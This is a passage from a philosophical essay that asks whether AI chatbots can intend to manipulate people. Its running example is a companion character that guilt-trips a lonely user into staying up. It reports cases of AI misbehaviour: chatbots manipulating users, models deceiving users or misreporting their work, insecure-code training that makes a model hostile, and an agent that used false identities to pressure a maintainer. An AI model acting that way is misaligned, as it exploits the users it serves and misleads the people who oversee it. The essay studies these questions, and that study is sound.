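2. If those outcomes were guaranteed to turn out, in those situations, as they do under the agent's actual policy, some other available policy would be at least as good for the agent.
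3. No smaller set of outcomes or situations would make the other policy at least as good.

If *π* is the actual policy and *π*′ the alternative, the second condition is:

expected reward of *π* ≤ expected reward of *π*′ with those outcomes fixed as they are under *π*

The definition refers to sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, although none of these reasons would be enough alone. The last condition excludes side effects such as getting the charity's newsletter.

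Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what it believes. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

### Would it stop if she were staying anyway?

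To apply the definition to Rosa's chatbot, suppose it can choose between a guilt trip and a friendly goodbye, and gets a reward of 1 if the user stays and 0 if she leaves. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of user | Share | After a guilt trip | After a friendly goodbye |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Staying anyway | 20% | Stays | Stays |
| Susceptible to guilt | 40% | Stays | Leaves |
| Leaving whatever happens | 40% | Leaves | Leaves |

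The guilt trip earns 0.6 on average and the goodbye earns 0.2. If susceptible users were guaranteed to stay after a goodbye too, the goodbye would also earn 0.6, and the chatbot would have no reason to prefer the guilt trip. That satisfies the second condition, and a smaller guarantee wouldn't, so the chatbot intends to keep susceptible users like Rosa. It doesn't intend to keep users who would have stayed anyway, because the guilt trip made no difference to them.

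We can ask the same question about Rosa's guilt. If she stays because she feels guilty, a friendly goodbye that was guaranteed to make her feel guilty would also be as good as the guilt trip. In that case, the chatbot intends her guilt as a means of keeping her. But perhaps she stayed because the message ended with a question she wanted to answer. Guaranteeing the guilt would then not improve the goodbye, and the guilt would be a side effect.

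This difference matters because harmless systems can intend to influence people, just as they can have incentives to. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a recommender that shows a viewer addictive videos and one that shows her the comedies she likes both intentionally cause her to watch, since either could show her anything if she were certain to keep watching. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether each one intends to create a craving.

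### Testing for intention from outside

Nobody can simply look up a chatbot's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of their definition, based on behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system would do what is best for it in any circumstances and would change its behaviour only when it gained by doing so.

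A system's intention can differ from what its developers rewarded. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning, they rewarded an AI player for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later put the coin directly in front of the player, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for keeping users may not have learned to aim at keeping them.

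Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already said "banana", it agreed that a banana was a great choice, but if the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This comparison shows that the model wasn't responding to just any mention of fruit.

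The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Perhaps it hadn't connected the instructions with explosives until the user mentioned C-4, as Louis hadn't connected the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

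Rosa's chatbot raises a different problem. A researcher could have Rosa say, "I should go to bed, but I'm waiting for a call, so I'll be here for another hour." If the chatbot then dropped the guilt trip, it would pass the test for intending to keep her from leaving. But a model that only imitated novels would probably pass too, because characters in novels don't accuse people of leaving when they are staying.

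A better test would keep Rosa's goodbye the same and change what works on her. Suppose the chatbot has notes showing that she logs off at once when anyone tries to make her feel guilty but can never resist a riddle. A chatbot that has only learned to answer goodbyes with guilt trips will produce another guilt trip, while one that aims to keep her online will offer a riddle. A single riddle wouldn't prove much, because the chatbot could be copying fictional manipulators, who also change tactics. But if it chose the right tactic for many unusual users, copying would become a less plausible explanation. Even then, the aim might belong to a character the model was playing rather than to the model itself.

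### Between a bad effect and a full intention

Work on deception offers some intermediate positions. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* distinguishes misleading outputs that are by-products of training from those that a model selects as a means to an end. Dung takes systems that meet his minimal condition, that they can produce false beliefs in others to achieve their own goals, and compares them along five dimensions:

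- skillfulness, or how likely the system is to succeed
- learning
- deceptive inclination
- explicitness, or whether it has explicit internal representations
- situational awareness, or how much information it has about its circumstances

On this account, deception has many degrees between a simple trick and a human lie. If the chatbot told every departing user that it would be lonely, it might be deceptive in Dung's minimal sense but would score low on situational awareness. An agent that told each person a different false story, based on what it knew about them, would score higher.

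Berger, who also publishes as Thormann, thinks strategic deception differs in kind from simpler deception. He defines it using generalised beliefs and desires, states that together tend to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. Changing either one must be able to change the system's behaviour. A thermostat has them in a very limited way, because it turns on the heating when it "believes" the room is at 17 degrees and "desires" 20. A table doesn't, even if its makers want people to sit at it, because it can't behave differently.

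For Berger, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false that it "believes" is false, and does so because it "desires" her to believe it and "believes" that its behaviour will make her do so. In his example, a model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post to convince her. The model might meet Dung's minimal condition if convincing her helps to please her, but it doesn't strategically deceive her, because its internal states represent the claim as true.

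Berger also doesn't count reflexes, such as an opossum playing dead whenever it is afraid, as strategic deception. A chatbot that had learned to agree with everyone would be like the opossum, but one that adjusted its agreement to what each user was inclined to believe could count as strategically deceptive.

The same approach could apply to manipulation if some other effect replaced false belief. The chatbot would strategically manipulate Rosa if it "desired" her to feel guilty so that she would stay, and "believed" its message would make her do so. This account would also cover guilt trips that contain no false statement. But Berger requires these states to exist because they were useful in training or because a designer intended them, so the account would exclude a chance duplicate of the chatbot, as Pepp and colleagues' condition does.

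### What do agents' actions show?

An agent sometimes states an aim in its written reasoning. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had said it, the model moved on to "banana". This match between reasoning and behaviour is better evidence of an aim than the reasoning alone, which may not have produced the behaviour. But the researchers had given the model its goal, so this doesn't show that models acquire such goals without instructions.

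*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* looks for deception where nobody has given the model a hidden goal, using questions about chains of contacts between people. In one case, a chain was missing a link, and a model invented one in its written reasoning and concluded that the chain was complete. This could be deliberate fabrication or a careless mistake. To tell which, we would need evidence of whether the model had registered the gap and whether the invention served some purpose.

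Changing tactics after a failure is stronger evidence of a manipulative aim than a single suspicious sentence, because it connects several actions to one result. When the user said "apple", GPT-4 suggested a tropical fruit that monkeys love. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment also changed tactics when a judge removed its false claims, and began to talk users out of their trips. But that change happened over rounds of training, so it doesn't show that the assistant pursued an aim within any one conversation.

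In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a software program. False identities look more purposeful than a guilt trip because they work only if someone believes in them, so an agent that uses them seems to be relying on what another person will think. Applying Ward and colleagues' test would mean asking whether the agent would have dropped the false identities if the maintainer had already agreed to its request. An agent that kept using them anyway would look more like it was repeating a pattern.

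Models' inconsistent behavior is some evidence against their having manipulative aims. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* observes that models act abashed when caught misrepresenting their work, then do it again as if they had forgotten. A dishonest person would be more likely to get defensive or invent a cover story. The post concludes that models seem to lack a coherent motivation to be dishonest. This is a good reason not to attribute a lasting dishonest character to them, but an aim can be short-lived. GPT-4's aim of getting someone to say "banana" lasted for one conversation, which is long enough for a similar aim to keep Rosa up.

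In an experiment Berger describes, Yang, Sun and Buzsaki (2024) told models to answer honestly or to lie. In models that could lie, the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final stages of processing when the models were told to lie. Replacing the lying patterns with honest ones produced honest answers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found that a model's internal activity represented what characters in stories believed. Neither result shows that a model represents how its own reply will affect the person reading it and chooses the reply for that reason. Berger suggests looking for such a representation while a model is deceiving someone, then disrupting it to see whether the deception stops.

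Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for finding beliefs and intentions inside models are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that even if we understood a model's calculations much better, we might not be able to tell which of them amount to an intention to deceive. In the case of Rosa's chatbot, evidence from its behaviour and evidence from inside the model could support each other. If the chatbot switched to riddles when guilt didn't work, and stopped doing so when researchers disrupted its representation of whether she would stay, it would be hard to deny that, in at least a thin sense, it aimed to keep her there.

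### Is a thin aim enough?

A thin aim is enough for some practical predictions. If the chatbot aims to keep Rosa, a filter that blocks guilt trips will probably lead it to try something else. The filter may solve the problem if the chatbot has only copied a line. These predictions hold whether or not the chatbot is conscious.

Whether a thin aim is enough for manipulation depends on which intention manipulation requires. On Baron's account, a manipulator intends to get someone to do something and has too little concern for her as an agent. The chatbot could have that intention, but it is unclear whether something that may be incapable of concern can have too little of it. On Noggle's account, a manipulator who uses guilt tries to make someone feel guiltier than he thinks she should. The recommender had no view about what anyone should feel, but a chatbot may have something closer to one.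 If asked how guilty a person should feel about going to bed, it would presumably answer "not at all". If researchers found that it made Rosa feel guilty while representing her guilt as unwarranted, it would come close to meeting even Noggle's requirement.

A defender of the intent requirement could still say that these are only imitations of intentions, but she would then need to explain what they lack and why it matters to manipulation. She can reasonably reject the thermostat's "desires", which are too simple to include anything about other people. It is harder to reject an aim that includes Rosa's feelings, adapts to her in particular and explains why the chatbot wrote what it did. These features account for much of the difference between Brandon's innocent invitation to Alice and a manipulative one.

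Blame requires more than a manipulative aim. Keshet points out that we don't blame people for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure, because the harm doesn't express anything they stand by. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to recognise an action as its own and answer for it. A chatbot can write an apology for manipulating someone, but if it does the same to the next user, the apology doesn't seem to have committed it to anything.

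Keshet's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion about aims than about blame. A three-year-old who fakes a stomach ache to keep her father in the room has an aim, perhaps a slightly manipulative one. Her father may realize she is pretending and still not think she deserves much blame.

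## When a model plays a character, whose intention is it?

Suppose Rosa's companion chatbot plays a character named Theo. The company behind the app rents the language model from a developer and starts every conversation with instructions that describe Theo as affectionate and clingy. Rosa has just moved to a new city and has few people to talk to. When she says goodnight, Theo begs her not to go, saying he can't bear the silence after she leaves.

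Theo has no silence to bear between Rosa's messages, since the model does nothing for her until the next one arrives. Theo seems to want her company, but he is a fictional character. If manipulation requires an intention, and the only intention here is his, perhaps nobody is manipulating Rosa.

### The model as improviser

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model plays characters who have beliefs and intentions but literally has none itself. If the text it has to continue begins by describing a clingy companion, the plausible continuation is what a clingy companion would write. The model can also behave like someone who sets out to deceive, because it is playing a deceiver. On their view, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no hidden schemer choosing the characters.

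Users can change which character a model plays without meaning to. Rejected lovers are common in novels and films, so a model may start playing one if the conversation begins to sound like a love story. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly claimed to be in love with a user, which Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted from a search engine.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to someone improvising, not to an actor who has studied a script. In their example, a player asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object and remembering it. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but it may name a different one if the player regenerates that reply. Shanahan and colleagues therefore also call the model a simulator, which maintains many possible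 characters and rules some out as the conversation goes on.

Theo's motives may be like the object in the game. He could be sincerely hurt that Rosa is leaving, or pretending to be because guilt has worked before. Both fit what he has said so far, and the model may not have settled on either. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. A model that reasons in writing before it replies might commit to Theo's motives the same way.

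An improvised character can still pursue an aim skilfully. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to deceive the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. Like the switch from guilt to riddles, adapting the deception to each buyer would be good evidence of an aim, but it wouldn't show whether the aim is the model's or the dealer's.

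### Where would a character's intention be?

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes infer what a text's author believes and wants, and use this to predict what comes next. He demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes all of them, even those that contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

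A simple program could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it wrote like one 89 per cent of the time. The model as a whole had no consistent view of the imaginary world, because it contradicted itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that the model's representation of an author steered its words much as a person's intentions steer hers, although the model itself wasn't an agent with something to communicate.

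If a companion model works like this, a state of the model corresponds to Theo's wish for company and helps to produce the plea, so the wish is more than a figure of speech. In Berger's thin sense of "desire", a state that steers the model's words towards keeping Rosa could also be the model's own desire, even if it is there only because Theo is supposed to be clingy.

A defender of the role-play view could answer that Shakespeare had to keep Iago's plan in mind to write Iago's speeches. The plan guided what Shakespeare wrote, but he wasn't planning to ruin anyone.

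### The character that training refines

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that have only learned to predict text, and they warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down with further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discuss the chatbots that people use. They suggest that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whom the model plays by default. Anthropic writes in a shorter account, *persona selection model*, that in an important sense "you're talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

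Part of the evidence is that the effects of training can spread in odd ways. Some models that learned to write insecure code when nobody had asked for it also began to say they wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues think that this training made the Assistant more like the sort of person who would sabotage someone's code. The training doesn't have this effect when users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful person might write it too.

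This explanation suggests that if a developer trained a model to plead with departing users, and nothing in the instructions called for a clingy character, the Assistant might become more manipulative in other conversations too. If the instructions did call for one, the pleading should be more likely to stay with Theo.

Researchers have also linked character traits to patterns of activity inside models. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns for traits such as sycophancy, and that strengthening a pattern brought out the trait. Both instructions and training affected these patterns. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening it changed how badly the model behaved after harmful training. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern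 that tracks how closely a model keeps to the Assistant's character, and that emotional conversations could move models away from that character.

The role-play view is most useful for explaining why a model's behavior shifts. The same model might advise Rosa to get some sleep in the developer's own app but beg her to stay up when it plays Theo in another app. A long, tearful conversation might also change its behavior, even if its instructions stay the same. A firm that wanted to stop the pleading would know to start by changing the description of Theo.

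### Who could have meant it?

At least five parties could have had the intention behind Theo's plea:

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Theo | The plea fits his personality | He is fictional |
| The model | Its internal states produced the words | With other instructions, it would tell Rosa to sleep well |
| The developer | It chose how to train the model | It may never have heard of Theo |
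| The deployer, whose app it is | It asked for a clingy character and may profit when Rosa stays | It didn't write the plea |
| Rosa | She chose Theo and plays along | She wants to go to bed |

We can infer little about the deployer's intention from the instruction until we know why the deployer gave it, even though the case against the deployer looks strong. A novelist who writes a clingy character doesn't usually mean to make her readers feel guilty. But if the deployer had run tests and found that clingy characters keep people in the app longer, it would be hard to believe that it only wanted a good story.

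Users sometimes ask for such characters themselves. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) discusses a woman who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend and described him as dominant, possessive and protective, but also sweet. ChatGPT also added to the story, for instance by giving him two other lovers. If Rosa had asked for a clingy companion, she would have helped create Theo's character. But even if she enjoyed hearing at noon that Theo misses her, she might still want to go to bed at midnight.

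The intention may also be divided, with the firm intending the end and the model intending the means. The firm wants Rosa to keep talking but may never have thought about guilt, while the model, playing Theo, uses guilt without aiming to increase the firm's revenue. Someone who thinks a manipulator must intend both the end and the means would have to say that nobody manipulates Rosa, even if the arrangement reliably keeps her up.

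### Aims that no character has

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the character. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own, and the character is a mask it could take off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. An intermediate view is that the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.

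Such a mechanism could keep Rosa in the app even if no character wanted her to stay. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user's interest fades. Rosa might get a gossip, then a man with a secret, then a friend who needs advice about his sister. The gossip only wants to gossip and the friend only wants advice, so if anything is aimed at keeping Rosa in the app, it is the switching between characters.

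Marks and colleagues show how deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies because Bob doesn't know who won, but the user may still get a false idea of what the system knows.

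It isn't clear how far real models work like this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, an innocent question about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water. They had the model continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In 88 per cent of cases it wrote that the coin had chosen the dice question, and in 1 per cent that it had chosen the poisoning request. In many variations of this test, the model favoured the task that the Assistant prefers, while the version from before its later training typically gave both results about equal chances.

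The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words that weren't the Assistant's. Perhaps the model itself has preferences, or perhaps the traits of its usual character carry over into everything it writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations give much evidence either way.

Researchers could look for an aim behind a companion app's character by replacing Theo with someone who enjoys solitude. If the model then said goodnight to Rosa without pleading, Theo's pleading probably came from his description. If the new character also kept finding reasons for her to stay, the aim would be harder to attribute to either character.

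### The stage and the street

An actor playing Iago lies to Othello every night but deceives no one, because everyone in the theatre knows it is a play. Suppose he then practises another part on a passer-by, telling her that his daughter is in hospital and he can't afford a taxi. She gives him twenty pounds. He is still playing a part, but he has really deceived her. The fictional father can't take anyone's money, so the intention that matters is the actor's.

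Like the fictional father, Theo can't act on a real person, yet Rosa really stays up. In the street, we can set the father aside and look for the actor's intention. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, nobody plays Theo the way the actor plays the father. A closer comparison may be an actor whose director sends him into the street and lets him believe that the passers-by are in the play. The actor doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but the director may, and in Rosa's case the director would be the firm.

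Unlike the passer-by, Rosa knows that Theo is made up. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that we should understand talking to chatbots as a game of make-believe. On this view, the chatbot's words are a prop, like a cup that children use as a stethoscope. The words are literally meaningless, but within the game they are a plea from Theo. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, consider what people imagine artificial agents are doing when nobody is looking. Theo's plea depends on this kind of imagining, because Rosa can hardly feel guilty about the silence unless she imagines him experiencing it.

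Fictionalism explains how chatbots can move people who aren't deluded about them. The woman with the possessive boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, but that he had real effects on her life. Kendall Walton, the philosopher whose theory of fiction Mallory builds on, calls what we feel at a horror film a "quasi-emotion" because it doesn't rest on a belief that anyone is in danger. Even if Rosa's guilt is only a quasi-emotion, she still loses sleep over it.

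People can also be manipulated by something they know is fiction. Suppose an actor playing a beggar asks the audience for money. They know he isn't a beggar and enjoy giving him their coins. If he returns the money after the show, the begging was part of the play. But if the theatre keeps it, and the director designed the scene to make people feel too guilty to refuse, the audience have reason to complain that they were manipulated.

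Users of companion apps can also find it harder than theatregoers do to tell where the fiction stops. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with many personalities, warns users that everything its characters say is made up. But Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies design chatbots to blur the boundary between fiction and reality, and they give this as one reason to hold the companies responsible. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, note that critics worry that people who respond to chatbots as if they were real may become dependent on them or open to exploitation.

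### When does pretending stop?

Shanahan and colleagues accept that role-play can do real harm. If a model can send emails or use a bank account, someone who has lost money to it will get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. They write that the distinction between an agent that role-plays acting for itself and one that really acts for itself then starts to look "a little moot".

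This could mean only that the harm is the same either way. One could go further and argue that a stable character who governs what a system does in the world is no longer a pretence. People who pretend usually keep their own beliefs and aims. An actor playing Iago will drop the part if the theatre catches fire. If a model, unlike the actor, has no aims besides those of its characters, it is hard to say what makes those aims merely pretended.

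This argument is more convincing for the Assistant than for Theo. The Assistant reappears in many conversations, and its preferences seem to show even in other people's lines. Theo depends on a page of instructions, and if someone at the firm changed "clingy" to "easy-going" there, his longing for Rosa might be gone by her next message.

Some definitions of manipulation don't require deciding whose intention it is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls a system's output manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Theo's plea could meet this definition whoever intended it.

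On Noggle's account, by contrast, the answer depends on whose intention we consider. If Theo is sincerely hurt, he thinks Rosa ought to feel guilty, so he isn't manipulating her, any more than the sulking child manipulates her parents. If he is only pretending to be hurt, he is manipulating her. If nothing in the model determines whether he is sincere, there may be no answer for Theo. The people at the firm presumably don't think anyone should feel guilty about going to bed, so if they meant Theo to make Rosa feel guilty, they are manipulating her even if he is sincere. Someone who accepts everything Shanahan and colleagues claim about role-play would still have to decide whether to judge the plea by Theo's standards or the firm's.

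## If nobody intended it, should it still be called manipulation?

Suppose the people who run Rosa's app can show that they never thought about guilt, and researchers find no aim in the model beyond playing Theo. Rosa still lost an hour's sleep because of Theo's plea. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the app manipulated her. Their disagreement would be about a word, but the word matters because saying that a chatbot manipulates people is a serious accusation, and because an engineer who has to stop a chatbot from manipulating users needs to know whether pleas like Theo's count.

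### Loose talk or a better concept

In their 2022 chapter, Pepp and colleagues consider treating talk of machine "manipulation" as loose talk, as when someone says her phone thinks she is still in Paris without believing that phones can think. Jongepier and Klenk summarise this strategy as using the concept as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so. A philosopher who thinks manipulation requires an intention could then keep her definition and still warn people about the recommender.

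Loose talk about the phone works because we know it means that the phone has recorded the wrong location. It is less clear what "the recommender manipulates people" means. In their piece for Cardiff University, Pepp and colleagues consider whether people who say such things really mean that the designers are manipulating us. But that would make the statement false in the case of the Instagram engineer. Other people might mean that the videos are addictive, or just that they dislike them. A firm deciding which of two recommenders to withdraw needs to know which machines we should describe this way, and it can't learn that from loose talk.

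Pepp and colleagues also present an "ameliorative" approach, which asks what purpose a concept serves and which version of it would serve that purpose best. Biologists did something like this when they stopped counting whales as fish. The new usage was more useful for explaining how animals are related, even though the old one wasn't mistaken about what whales look like.

Pepp and colleagues have practical purposes in mind. People want to know who is responsible for the harm algorithms do, and to prevent some of it. If they use a concept of manipulation that requires intention, they will look for an engineer who meant to cause the harm, and there may not be one. With an intention-free concept, they can call the algorithm the manipulator and ask whether the company took enough care before releasing it. Pepp and colleagues think that if we can't find such a concept, we may have to admit we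 don't know what we mean when we say machines manipulate us.

These are good reasons to drop the intention requirement, but they don't clearly support the concept that Pepp and colleagues propose, under which an influence is manipulative only if it exists partly because it bypasses people's reasoning. Their concept excludes a guilt trip that a model has merely copied from novels, but a company should take precautions against that too. Their condition is more useful for predicting what a system will do after further training. An ameliorative approach can therefore recommend different concepts for different purposes.

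### What makes one concept better than another?

Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing a concept. On the narrow standard, a definition of manipulation is good if it captures all the cases of manipulation and nothing else, even if nobody can use it. On the broad standard, the effects of using the definition also matter, for instance when people design a product or write a policy. Klenk doesn't say which standard we should prefer, and he doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose between concepts.

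He does argue that the choice isn't "just about words", because engineers who start from different definitions will probably build different systems. Suppose the makers of Rosa's app define manipulation as hidden influence. They could put a notice above every conversation saying that Theo's personality is meant to keep her talking, and the app would pass. If they define it as influence that bypasses reasoning, they may have to change what Theo says, since Rosa could read the notice and still feel guilty.

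Klenk applies both standards to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which lists several ways in which an influence can be manipulative, such as bypassing deliberation. By the narrow standard, the list includes too much if even one item covers influence that isn't manipulative. Bypassing deliberation does, because people usually accept what others tell them without deliberating, and a passer-by who tells you the time isn't manipulating you. The list does better by the broad standard, because programs that detect hate speech already work from similar lists. But Klenk thinks it would leave designers unsure what to prevent and would complicate regulation, since different kinds of manipulation might be wrong for different reasons and need different responses.

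That last objection isn't very strong. "Injury" covers both burns and broken legs, which have different causes and need different treatment, and doctors still find the word useful. A definition that requires intent has a more serious practical problem. It excludes websites that exploit their visitors through a design that an automated test picked as the most effective.

The broad standard shouldn't settle the question either. A campaigner against screen time could define manipulation as anything that keeps people on their phones after midnight, and this might even get more people to bed. But the definition would include a good novel read on a phone, which doesn't deserve the bad reputation manipulation has because of people like Iago. Klenk says that a useful concept should cover whatever made people worried about manipulation in the first place, which rules out definitions like the campaigner's.

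### Graff's case for leaving the word aside

Graff thinks we can say what is wrong with much online influence without deciding whether it is manipulation. The standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which could belong to the company, to individuals within it or to the algorithm. Graff thinks a company's carefully controlled statements are poor evidence of what it intends, and that critics shouldn't rely on the disputed claim that algorithms have intentions.

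A company can also do things that no individual there intended. Graff quotes Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who say that a group may be able to foresee a harm even if none of its members could reasonably have foreseen it. At Rosa's app, one team might know that clingy characters keep people talking, and another that most conversations happen after midnight. If the teams don't share what they know, neither may be able to foresee the harm, and so neither could have intended it.

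This argument doesn't rule out intention. An internal memo could reveal that a manager wanted to exploit lonely users, and Graff's point about algorithms is advice about how to argue, not evidence that algorithms lack intentions. He is also writing about software that selects posts and advertisements, where the case for intentions is weaker than for agents built on language models. But he shows that a critic who has to prove intention will often fail, even when the harm was easy to predict.

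Giving up the intention creates a problem, as Graff acknowledges. Noggle doesn't have to say which beliefs and feelings are the right ones, because he judges manipulators by their own standards. Without the manipulator's standards, we need some other account of what makes an influence bad. Graff's account is based on personal autonomy, which he thinks requires at least two things. A person must be able to act for good reasons, and her choices must fit together with her own projects and commitments. Social media can interfere with either, in a particular choice or by wearing down an ability:

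| | Acting for good reasons | Following her own projects |
|---|---|---|
| In a particular choice | False news gives her a bad reason that looks like a good one | An advertisement tempts her while a passing mood makes her receptive |
| Over time | She becomes worse at concentrating and weighing evidence | She loses the confidence to stick to her plans |

Suppose Alice has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. The social network she uses shows her concert advertisements when she feels insecure, because that is when she is most likely to buy tickets. She may have a good reason to go to any one concert, and missing one evening of French hardly matters. But if this happens week after week, she never learns French, and she may come to feel that she doesn't really control her evenings. Telling her why she sees the advertisements might help her judge each concert, but it wouldn't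 necessarily protect her plan to learn French.

A company can't know about everyone's French lessons, but Graff replies that it can still predict the general result of using software that detects people's moods and exploits them whenever this is profitable. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that said the company could tell when teenagers felt anxious, stressed or useless. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

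Graff concludes that online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something else justifies it. He compares this to a housing company that neglects a building until it collapses on the tenants, which is wrong whatever the company intended. Nys and Engelen object to views like this on the grounds that accidental features of people's surroundings often make them act irrationally anyway. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so a company can be at fault for making people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise have been.

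By this rule, Theo's plea is probably wrong. It interferes with Rosa's plan to go to bed by playing on her loneliness, and the firm could have predicted this and given Theo a different personality. The rule applies whether or not Theo is sincere and whether or not training favoured the plea, so it would also cover a guilt trip the model had copied from a novel. It would even cover a chatbot that predictably gave wrong opening hours for museums, since Graff counts falsehoods among the bad reasons that threaten autonomy. This is reasonable in a rule about preventable harm, but it means the rule doesn't distinguish manipulation from carelessness with facts.

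Graff stays neutral on whether the influence he describes is manipulation. He follows Barnhill, who advises in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* that we look for the feature that made people complain. But people who have to apply an existing rule against manipulation can't be neutral. Klenk points out that the European Union's AI Act explicitly targets manipulation, so somebody has to decide what the word covers. Graff also acknowledges that his examples illustrate the risks but don't prove that they materialise, and that research on social media and self-esteem has been somewhat inconclusive.

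### Is the everyday distinction confused?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic about the concept of manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he looks for a definition that could guide a future AI designed to work somewhat like a human brain. Such an AI would have to explain surprising things to people, which might change what they want. Byrnes would call that "counsel" if it went well and "manipulation" if it didn't, and he can't find a principled way to tell them apart.

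He thinks the ordinary distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict every movement of her hand, but we can predict that the cup will reach her mouth. We explain this by saying she wants coffee, and we intuitively stop the explanation there. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back through you to Bob's free will and stop there, so we say he manipulated you.

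But wants have causes too, such as an empty stomach or an earlier conversation. If we trace causes back far enough, no action begins with the person who performs it. Byrnes expects that the better an AI could predict people, the less sense the distinction between their own choices and choices that came from outside would make to it. He also says people tend to call an effect on someone "influence" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, which is why the book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation might similarly manipulate people and think of it as helpful advice.

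Byrnes considers several replacements. One is to penalise the AI for changing what people want at all, but even true information can do that. Another is to ask whether the AI moves a person towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, which is similar to Tarsney's test but more demanding. He thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it. A third is to have the AI give people information without trying to affect what they end up wanting. He likes how well this fits our intuitions, but he doubts that anyone can explain a difficult idea without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. His current guess is that manipulation has no precise definition that would help make AI safe.

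This doesn't show that the everyday distinction is useless. People can reliably tell sunrise from sunset even if they think the sun goes round the earth. Bob's lie is also easy to describe without free will, since he gave you a false belief and you wouldn't have pressed the button without it. The definitions from Tarsney, Klenk, and Pepp and colleagues don't mention uncaused choices either. Byrnes's argument is most worrying when an influence changes what someone wants without any false statements, as a year of flattery might do to Priya.

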